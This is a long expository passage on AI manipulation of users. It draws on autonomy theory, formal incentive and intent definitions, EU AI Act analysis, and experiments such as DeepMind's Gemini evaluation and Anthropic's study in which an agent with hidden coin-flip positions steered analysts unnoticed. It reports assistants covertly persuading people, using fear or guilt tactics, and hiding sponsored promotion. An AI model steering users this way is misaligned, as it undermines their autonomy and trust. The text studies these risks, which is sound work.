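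Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what makes a desire one's own. Roughly, people act freely when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. If Ruth enjoys detective novels and is happy to be someone who enjoys them, her taste is her own. Frankfurt's example of the opposite case is an addict who doesn't want to be moved by his desire for a drug. Critics asked why a higher-order desire (a desire about one's desires) should have this authority, since it is itself only a desire. Frankfurt later answered that a person can identify with a desire wholeheartedly, with no conflict left to resolve. But an outside influence might have produced the wholeheartedness as well as the desire.

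### Engineered desires

Alfred Mele described such a case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more publications, so he has Beth brainwashed overnight without her knowledge. She wakes up with Ann's values, including Ann's desires about what to desire. The change surprises Beth, but when she thinks about it she wholeheartedly approves.

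On Frankfurt's theory, Beth governs herself as much as Ann does. Frankfurt accepted this kind of conclusion, and wrote in 1975 that how people came to identify with their desires is irrelevant to whether they act freely. He made an exception for cases where a manipulator controls a person's every state from moment to moment. An assistant that adjusts its influence every day is somewhat closer to such a manipulator than the dean is, though it doesn't dictate what Ruth thinks.

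Mele concluded that the new values aren't Beth's own. The brainwashing bypassed her ability to assess and control what she valued, she can't realistically get rid of the new values, and she didn't arrange the brainwashing herself. If she had hired the brainwashers to cure her laziness, the verdict might be different. His theory is historical, because it distinguishes two people who are now alike by how they became that way. The theory fits most people's reaction to the case. But nobody chose the values they had as a small child, so a historical theory has to explain why an ordinary upbringing doesn't count as a slower kind of brainwashing.

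John Christman developed another historical theory, which has two main versions. In 1991, he asked whether the person would have resisted the change if she had paid attention to it as it happened, as the old Beth surely would have. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked whether she would feel alienated from her values if she reflected on how she got them, and the new Beth might not. Christman also required that nothing distort this reflection, so he could still reject her approval if the brainwashing had damaged her ability to assess her values. But if the dean's team had changed only her values and left her judgement intact, they seem to count as autonomous under the later version. Choosing between the two versions therefore means choosing between the earlier and the later person, as with January's Ruth and December's Ruth.

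Relational theories hold that a person's autonomy depends on the people and institutions around them. In the mild form that Susser and colleagues adopt, people learn to think for themselves from others and need a society that offers them worthwhile options. Marina Oshana went further in 1998, arguing that people whom others control aren't autonomous, however contented they are. She also required independent reflection, so she would object to the way the dean changed Beth. But she would object to Beth working for a man with so much control over her life even if he had never used it.

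Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) focuses on that power. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody is able to interfere in one's choices at will. The slave of a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because the master could give one at any time. Beth was therefore unfree even before the night of the brainwashing, and so was Ann, because the dean could have brainwashed her too whenever her output fell. Pettit's theory is about freedom and doesn't cover whose values are authentic, but it identifies something wrong in Ann's situation that the other theories could easily miss.

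### Wanting only what is available

People's desires can also adjust to their circumstances without anyone trying to influence them. Jon Elster called such desires adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He distinguished them from desires that people change deliberately, as when someone with a bad knee decides to learn to love swimming.

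Such adjustments make satisfaction a poor measure of how people are doing. Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India were generally badly deprived. The survey measured how people judged their health, which isn't quite the same as what they wanted, but it suggests that people with little reason to expect good health may stop reporting that they lack it.

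Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if being free meant only that nothing frustrated one's desires, a prisoner could become free by learning to want to stay in his cell. Similarly, if an assistant offers Ruth only detective novels and she stops wanting anything else, she will no longer be frustrated, but the assistant still won't be offering her other books. Someone who looked only for manipulative messages would find none, because the assistant changed her options and left her to adjust.

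A preference can adapt to circumstances and still deserve respect. A singer who loses her voice and comes to love teaching has adapted well. Calling people's preferences adaptive can also become an excuse to ignore what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint, that experts can use the charge of manipulation to override choices they disapprove of, particularly those of people outside the elite. If Ruth says she likes her detective novels, someone who wants to overrule her should have better evidence than their own preference for poetry.

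### The honest assistant that changes its user

Suppose Ruth's assistant means well, never lies, and gives good reasons for each recommendation. Over several years, it turns her from a wide reader into a contented reader of detective novels.

| Account | Does it condemn the assistant? |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, trickery, pressure | No, as long as Ruth thinks about the recommendations, the reasons are sound and she can easily ignore them. |
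| Hidden influence | Only if the assistant aimed to change her tastes and kept this from her. |
| Indifference | No if it chose its reasons to inform her. Yes if training made it use whatever pleased her. |
| Frankfurt | No, if she is wholeheartedly happy with the tastes she has. |
| Mele | No, if the change went through her own judgement and she could have resisted it. |
| Christman | On the 1991 version, yes if she would have resisted the change had she seen it happening. On the 2009 version, no if she can look back on it without feeling alienated. |
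| Relational theories | On Oshana's version, yes if she now depends on an assistant that she can't effectively challenge. |
| Pettit | Yes, if the assistant or its developer can influence her choices at will, even if neither ever misuses that power. |

On most accounts of manipulation, the assistant didn't manipulate Ruth, because it treated her fairly at each step. Manipulation therefore doesn't cover everything that worries critics of intent alignment. They can still object to what happened to Ruth, but they will usually need a historical or relational theory of autonomy, or an argument about power.

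Frankfurt's theory would be a particularly risky basis for a safety rule. Suppose the assistant changed Ruth's tastes but left her wishing that she still read widely. Under the theory, this conflict between her desires would be a problem, but it would disappear if the assistant also removed the wish. A developer who tested only for inner conflict would give a better score to the assistant that had changed her more.

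Pettit's objection is easier for a government or a company to act on, because nobody would have to decide which of Ruth's tastes are authentic. Ruth would need to be able to see how the assistant was influencing her, challenge that influence, and move to a rival without losing her records. The developer would have to answer to someone for changes to the system. Those protections would answer much of Pettit's objection, even if Ruth still read nothing but detective novels.

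## Whether manipulation can be defined formally and tested

To keep an assistant from manipulating people, engineers need something they can measure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al.) suggests looking at whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether its influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Researchers have proposed ways to measure each of these, but none yet works reliably on a real assistant.

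### Incentive

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its nodes represent the system's decisions, the scores it is meant to raise, and any other relevant variables. In a diagram of a recommender scored on clicks, one arrow runs from this week's recommendation to this week's click. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's state next week (their tastes, mood and opinions), and a third runs from that state to next week's click. The recommender can therefore raise its later score by changing the user.

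Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an instrumental control incentive. A system has one over a variable if its decision's effect on that variable, considered separately from the decision's other effects, changes its score. They proved that such an incentive is possible only if the arrows in a causal diagram lead from the decision to the variable and on to the score.

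The model of Ruth's Saturdays shows how the definition works. Over two weeks, the best policy opened with a detective novel and averaged 14.5 points. If the policy still opens with that novel but Ruth reaches the second Saturday curious, as a varied book would have left her, the total is 6 + 7 = 13. The other 1.5 points came from the chance of settling her taste, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over it. If the assistant plans for only one Saturday, no arrow leads from her later taste to its score, and the incentive disappears.

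A missing path in the graph rules the incentive out, but as *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) explains, a path shows only that the incentive may be present. The graph also can't show how strong the incentive is. A maths tutor scored on exam results and a betting app scored on its users' losses both score higher by changing what their users believe, and their graphs could look identical.

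Somebody also has to draw the diagram, and it's hard to separate Ruth's beliefs from her preferences. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reported in 2023 that nobody had yet applied the method to language models. Language models are a harder case because looking only at a model's objective would miss any manipulative habits it had copied from its training text.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by changing how the recommender is scored. Its score would depend on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, so changing those tastes would not raise it. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if people saw that post by itself.

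*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that the absence of an incentive to influence one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose a designer stops rewarding the assistant for changing Ruth's taste but still rewards it when her shelves fill up with books she will finish. The assistant may fill them with detective novels, and she will probably develop a taste for them.

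### Intent

A system may have an incentive but never act on it, perhaps because it never learned an effective way to do so in training. A test for intent would identify the systems that reliably act on the incentive.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention roughly by whether an agent would still have acted if the action had made no difference to the outcome. If not, the agent intended the outcome. The paper gives the example of a runaway trolley heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. That person would pull the lever even if doing so had no effect on the man, so they don't intend his death. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the man's body stops the trolley. Pulling the lever would then be pointless unless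 the trolley hit him, so the person does intend for it to hit him.

In Carroll and colleagues' summary of the account, an agent intends an action, as opposed to an outcome, when it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects no alternative to turn out better.

Ruth's assistant first recommends a detective novel that earns 6, although a varied book would earn 7. It wouldn't recommend the novel if the novel had no effect on her taste, so by this test it intends to change her. If curious Ruth gave detective novels 8 instead of 6, the assistant would recommend them even with her taste fixed. By the same test it would then not intend the change, although she would be just as likely to end up settled.

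A definition Hal Ashton proposed, drawing on criminal law, gives a different answer in the second case. Under it, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The assistant with the mark of 8 could meet all four conditions, since settled Ruth will give it a 10. Whether it intends to change her therefore depends on whether foreseeing a welcome side effect counts as intending it.

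*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors, refined the first approach. Its test is, roughly, whether some other action would have been just as good if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Suppose that, in the original model, Ruth had an even chance of being settled by the second Saturday whatever she read on the first. A varied book would then average 7 + 8.5 = 15.5, against 14.5 for the detective novel, so the assistant chose the novel for its effect on her and therefore intended that effect. With the mark of 8, the same calculation gives 16 for the varied book and 17 for the novel, so the assistant did not intend the effect. Ward and co-authors also used their definition to infer the intentions of trained systems, including language models, from their behaviour.

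These calculations are easy because the model specifies the assistant's goals and what it expects to happen, but nobody can read those directly off a language model. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested the more practical check of changing how a system's actions affect the world and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. Researchers could retrain the assistant that frightened Ruth into keeping her savings, this time with simulated users who ignore frightening stories. If it stopped telling the stories, that would suggest it had told them for their effect. But the result would reflect the training as much as the assistant, because the original might go on telling such stories to people they don't move, out of something like habit.

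### Covertness

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They think manipulation probably requires covertness, which puts them on Susser and colleagues' side in the dispute about guilt trips.

Asking people whether a system is manipulative can produce wrong answers, because users can be mistaken about what the system is doing, and so can its designers. The question may also affect the answer, because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. Someone asked "Did the assistant try to change your mind?" may say yes out of politeness.

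Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, for example by asking them to predict what it will do. Ruth would do very well on this test, because by December she can predict that the assistant will suggest a detective novel every Saturday. But she may still not know that its suggestions changed her taste.

Asking separately about different kinds of ignorance would help. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour a broad definition of subliminal influence that covers three of them. A person may not know that something is trying to influence them, how the influence works, or what it does to their decisions and values. Ruth knows that the assistant recommends books and why it chose each one, so she is unaware only of how the recommendations affect her decisions and values. A test still needs a rule about which kinds of ignorance matter,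 since nearly every user of a language model is ignorant of how the model works.

### Harm

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proposed that an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. To measure harm to Ruth under this definition, someone would have to work out what she would be reading if the assistant had not influenced her.

Suppose detective novels made up 30% of her reading in January and 95% in December. The table uses invented figures to show how much of the increase is blamed on the assistant under different baselines.

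| Compared with | Detective novels in December under that baseline | Change blamed on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she was in January | 30% | 65 points |
| Ruth using only the library | 45% | 50 points |
| Ruth using a rival's assistant | 90% | 5 points |
| A designer's estimate of how tastes naturally develop | 55% | 40 points |
| What Ruth said in January that she would like | 40% | 55 points |

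Using Ruth's starting point as the baseline treats all change as damage, so a news service that taught her something about tax policy would score badly. Comparing her with how she would have turned out without the assistant avoids that problem, but the result changes tenfold depending on whether she would have used the library or a rival assistant instead. The "natural" course also depends on a designer's assumptions, and might itself be bad. If people left to themselves drift towards conspiracy theories, a system that speeds this up could look harmless.

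Asking Ruth what she wants comes closest to respecting her autonomy. Carroll and colleagues imagine Meta asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and taking the answer into account. A company that earns money from that time has a reason not to ask. All five rows measure only how far Ruth's reading moved, not whether a year of detective novels was bad for her.

Some researchers would define manipulation as any intentional influence on users, whether or not it causes harm. Under this definition, an AI maths tutor that made a pupil like algebra would be manipulating her, even if she had asked it to.

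### Removing the reward for changing people

A designer who can't say which changes are harmful could still make sure the system gains nothing by causing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do damage. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

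The paper's example is a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and an ordinary robot will push them into a river to get past. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and scores every action as though they were still on the path, pushing them gains nothing, and the robot takes the long path. If the person has fallen into the river by accident, the robot takes the short path, so it responds to changes in the person's position without having a reason to cause them.

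Ruth's assistant can use the same method, with a varied book as the default. It then treats her taste on the second Saturday as curious, whatever it does on the first. Opening with a detective novel scores 6 + 7 = 13 and opening with a varied book scores 14, so the assistant keeps her reading varied. The method supplies the objective that the two-week plan failed to provide, without the designer having to decide what Ruth ought to read.

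However, the method doesn't help if Ruth rates detective novels 8 while she is still curious. The assistant recommends them because they please her now, and each one has a 50% chance of settling her taste. After ten Saturdays, the chance that she is still curious is about 1 in 1,000. The influence continues because it never depended on a reward for changing her taste.

Farquhar and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the system's accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. But some drift remained, because even random recommendations caused it. Accurate recommendations caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

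Their method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many directions, but say this could fail if the content that most interests someone also happens to be what would radicalise them. Stability is hard to prove, and it looks doubtful for Ruth's taste in books.

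The calculation is also difficult outside a simulation. It requires knowing how Ruth's taste would have developed under one recommendation while the rest of her life went as it did under another. No experiment can observe that combination, so the designer has to estimate it. The designer also has to choose what counts as delicate, which again raises the question of which influences are acceptable.

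### Google DeepMind's experiments

Researchers can also study a system's effects on people instead of its incentives. Google DeepMind did this with its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They consider the process always harmful because it disrespects the person's judgement, but the outcome harmful only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change against their interests.

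They therefore measure both propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it.

The nine studies had 10,101 participants from crowd-working sites, with 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In each country, some people considered a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and others chose between a stronger and a gentler food supplement. Participants gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100.

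About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges while it followed hidden instructions to promote one side. For half of these people, the instructions were to use manipulative tactics, and for the other half they included only the goal and a ban on deceiving anyone or making things up.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could put some of their bonus payment towards a donation, an investment or a supplement trial. The researchers told them at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

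In the table, a view "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint to the promoted side. It "strengthened" if it started neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. The percentages come from the paper's counts.

| Topic and result | Cards | Gemini, given only the goal | Gemini, told to manipulate | Which Gemini groups clearly differed from the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
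| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | Both |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | Both |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | Both |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | Neither |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Both |
| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | Both |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | Neither |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | Both |
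| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Goal only, which did worse |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | Told to manipulate |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | Neither |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | Neither |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users. Results in India differed clearly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12.

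The gap between Gemini and the cards shouldn't be attributed to manipulation, because Gemini can answer questions, which a card can't do. Someone who moved money to the other fund may simply have understood the funds better after asking about them. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure *persuasive* efficacy.

Comparing the two Gemini groups is more informative, since both talked to a model with a hidden goal. They differed clearly in only three of the twelve rows: stronger views in finance, and both measures of belief in health. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, where another language model checked each reply for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. It flagged at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and 8.8% when it had only the goal. Yet the instructions made no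 clear difference to any policy result.

People were less likely to be persuaded when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it cast doubt on their sources of information or disparaged some group. These are only correlations. Gemini may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting.

The count of tactics also depends on an automated judge that is less reliable on harder cases, which are the ones philosophers argue about. The judge agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases. On a small sample of those cases, experts and laypeople agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance.

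The assistant that talked Ruth out of her nephew's bookshop by putting true facts in a frightening order might score zero on Akbulut and colleagues' test. The test counts something as an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates or invents dangers, and the dangers Ruth faced were real. Akbulut and colleagues designed the test for a model that pushes a conclusion in one conversation, and it works better for that than earlier tests that used simulated people. But it can't detect a change that takes a year, so the reading assistant would certainly score zero.

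### The prohibition in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban covers only systems that meet all of its conditions. The assistant that frightened Ruth into keeping her £80,000 is a useful test case because she was glad of the result ten years later.

| What the ban requires | Does Ruth's savings assistant meet it? |
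|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system. | Yes. |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. | Arguably, if training taught it to frighten people because that works. |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. | Perhaps, if fear kept her from properly considering her nephew's plan. |
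| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken. | Yes. She would have invested. |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group. | Almost certainly not. She kept her money. Her nephew lost an investor, but he had no claim to the investment. |

The ban therefore doesn't cover the assistant, even if everyone agrees that it manipulated her. Other laws, such as those on unfair commercial practices, might still apply.

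The European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, explain the conditions but don't bind the courts. Under the guidelines, "purposefully manipulative" covers techniques that are designed to undermine a person's autonomy or that objectively aim to do so. This could include a technique that a system learned in training and nobody at the company chose. The company doesn't have to intend harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts and whether it builds up over time. Ordinary persuasion that is transparent and respects people's choices is allowed.

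The reading assistant would probably fall outside the ban sooner. It gave Ruth honest reasons, so it is hard to identify a forbidden technique, and a year of reading detective novels is not significant harm. The ban also applies only if a system distorted her *behaviour*. Commenting on Parliament's draft of June 2023, Franklin and colleagues wanted the ban to cover preferences too, but the final text kept the word "behaviour". They worried that a system could change what people want now and affect what they do much later, when the connection would be hard to show.

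Franklin and colleagues also tried to define an informed decision as one in which the person understands the decision, has accurate information, understands the AI's influence, and is free from manipulation. The last condition makes the definition partly circular, since the Act uses impaired decisions to help identify illegal manipulation.

A good reason to require significant harm is that it keeps the ban from covering tutors, fitness apps and most advertising. But the requirement also makes breaches hard to detect before a system goes on sale. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so they measured tactics and small changes in belief and spending. Their results suggest that a regulator couldn't safely infer harm from tactics, because a model that manipulated more often wasn't consistently better at changing people's minds.

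## Whether people notice when AI shapes their judgement

People can protect themselves from an AI's influence by complaining, giving low ratings or switching to a rival, but only if they notice the influence. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew doubt that people reliably notice, but the laboratory evidence they cite is mostly about small hand movements. Experiments in which people work with an AI assistant are more relevant.

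People can notice one part of an influence and miss another. For example, Ruth knows that her assistant recommends detective novels, but she may not know how much this has changed her choices or why it picks those books.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that when experts hand work to an AI agent, the agent does the coding and calculation while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

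Each participant spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse invented data about a fictional farming cooperative. They estimated the productivity gain from an advisory programme and recommended whether to extend it to all the cooperative's farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board was looking for a gain of about 3–4%.

Along the way, the participants had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never misstate the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

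*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the options, and *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a news report from the Ukrainian outlet OBOZ.UA, gives the results for each choice.

| Choice | Options | Participants who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
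| How to compare farms | Adjust for existing differences, or compare changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

On average, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. An option's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%). A coin flip decided which side the agent took, so differences between the analysts can't easily explain a gap that large.

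Some participants had stated a view before the agent argued for its side. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The 60% figure probably rests on only about two dozen cases. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI website, the agent spoke first on 77% of the choices. Participants had therefore already taken a side on at most 46 of the 200, and because a coin flip decided which side the agent argued, it would have disagreed with them on about half of those. The effect is too large to attribute to chance, but with so few cases the true rate of switching after disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

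### The weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of participants recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. Participants could also recommend postponing the decision. With this third answer included, TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report on the experiment, gives a p-value of 0.037 without adjustments and 0.069 in the researchers' main analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants.

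A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the agent had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Both p-values here come from one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Counting both directions would double them to about 0.07 and 0.14. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that arguing directly for a policy changed what people recommended.

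By that stage, though, participants had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, and the agent had already influenced how they produced it. Suppose the programme raises yield by 5% per hectare but by only 2% per unit of operating cost. It passes the threshold if an analyst uses the first measure but fails if they use the second. Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue from the four coin flips on method alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating with new participants.

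They also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The effect was 23 percentage points, but it could well be due to chance (p = 0.11).

### What the analysts noticed

Participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

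The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. People who have to justify a choice usually give reasons without saying where each one came from. For example, an analyst might write that she used yield per hectare because farms record their costs differently, while remembering that the agent pointed this out. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, concludes that participants were apparently unaware that they were passing off the agent's analysis as their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues are more careful, and leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

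Nor were the 52% clearly wrong. They were rating the recommendation, which was the decision the agent influenced least directly.

Comparing participants gives better evidence. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent influenced people who called the recommendation their own about as much as it influenced those who gave the agent most of the credit. People who had followed the agent every time were also as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. People's sense of ownership and their confidence were therefore poor indicators of how much the agent had influenced them.

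Six participants guessed that the experiment was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected that a coin flip had determined the agent's opinion. They had no particular reason to, because they could see the agent openly arguing for its opinion but couldn't see where that opinion came from.

### Hidden steering or good advice

TecnoAndroid points out that accepting a sound argument doesn't mean giving up intellectual independence. Both options were defensible, so an analyst with no strong preference lost little by taking the one that came with a good argument. The participants knew statistics but were new to farming, and had limited time. On this reading, the 86% mostly shows how people choose between options they find about equally good. It doesn't show what they would have done if the agent had pressed for a clearly worse method, which its instructions ruled out.

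But most of these analysts would presumably have defended the opposite choices if the coins had landed the other way. When a knowledgeable adviser recommends an option, listeners normally assume that the adviser compared it with the alternatives and found it better, but here a coin had picked it. KIberblick adds that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and that on 39% of the choices participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. By Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, this could count as manipulation even though every argument was honest, because the analysts misunderstood why the agent was arguing for that option.

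The two readings are compatible. Each analyst may have behaved sensibly, given what she knew. But her client will take her choice of method as an expert's independent judgement, when in this experiment random assignment largely determined it. A reviewer who checks the report for mistakes won't find one, because nothing is wrong with the method.

Outside the experiment, where no coin toss assigns the agent a side, it may still lean the same way for every analyst. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts followed these natural leanings as often as they followed the assigned ones, and made each of the four choices independently, about 55% of teams using the agent would choose the same combination of methods, compared with 6% if every choice were an even split. Many readers would take that agreement as confirmation,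 much as the residents who consulted one AI model about a flood barrier would have been impressed by their unanimous vote.

Nobody knows whether analysts would follow an AI's natural leanings that often, since Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately strengthened the leanings to measure their effect. They also used only one task, and registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Nearly a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years or less. More experienced people might resist better, although 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report, says that neither experience, education nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect. With 50 participants, the researchers could have missed any such difference that wasn't large.

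The experiment also has no fair comparison with people working alone. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one, and they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent. But they had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain these differences. If it does prevent errors, analysts have a good reason to take its advice seriously, which would make their deference on the four choices easier to defend.

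### Assistants with a hidden aim

Other researchers have given assistants an aim that conflicts with the user's interests. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and co-authors randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants. One was neutral, another had a hidden aim of steering users towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a set of psychological strategies to achieve it. Participants considered either a financial decision or an emotional one, such as how to handle a conflict with someone, and rated their options before and after the conversation.

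| Assistant | Moved towards a harmful option, financial | Moved towards a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim added between 26 and 30 percentage points, and the strategies added nothing further. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's evaluation, explicit instructions to manipulate made little difference once Gemini had a side to promote. A developer who only banned specific tactics might therefore leave most of the effect in place. The shifts in ratings don't show whether people recognised the aim, because someone can suspect an AI of promoting a side and still be persuaded.

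*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro at Princeton, directly measured whether people detect AI persuasion. About 2,000 people chose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a conversational assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the search page displayed sponsored books prominently, about 22% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected from random picking. When an assistant actively promoted them, about 61% did.

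Most participants did not notice that the assistant was promoting anything. When the researchers also told it to hide its intent, fewer than one in ten noticed. The books were real and participants got to keep them, so the choice was closer to everyday life than a hypothetical investment. But people have little at stake when choosing between free novels, and might look harder for bias when choosing a pension.

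These assistants had something to hide. The analysts' agent was an intermediate case. It had hidden instructions, but it had to be honest and had no aim that conflicted with the user's. None of the three experiments shows what happens when an assistant simply gives the advice it thinks best.

### Suggestions without persuasion

An assistant may affect people's judgement without arguing for anything. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments from July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants. People answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. Some saw an AI suggestion, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

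People who saw an AI suggestion were much less likely to say "I don't know". Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The fall in accuracy is partly due to the study's design, because real assistants are often right and following them then raises accuracy. The rise in confidence is more informative, because people who had noticed they were relying on an unverified suggestion should have become less sure of their answers, or at least no surer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this condition "epistemia", in which a plausible answer takes the place of checking. The participants could presumably see that the suggestion came from an AI, but they seem to have misjudged how much evidence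 it provided.

People can also fail to notice when an assistant serves them badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting a strong model or a weaker one. For the same item, the strong model got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price in the market was $12.

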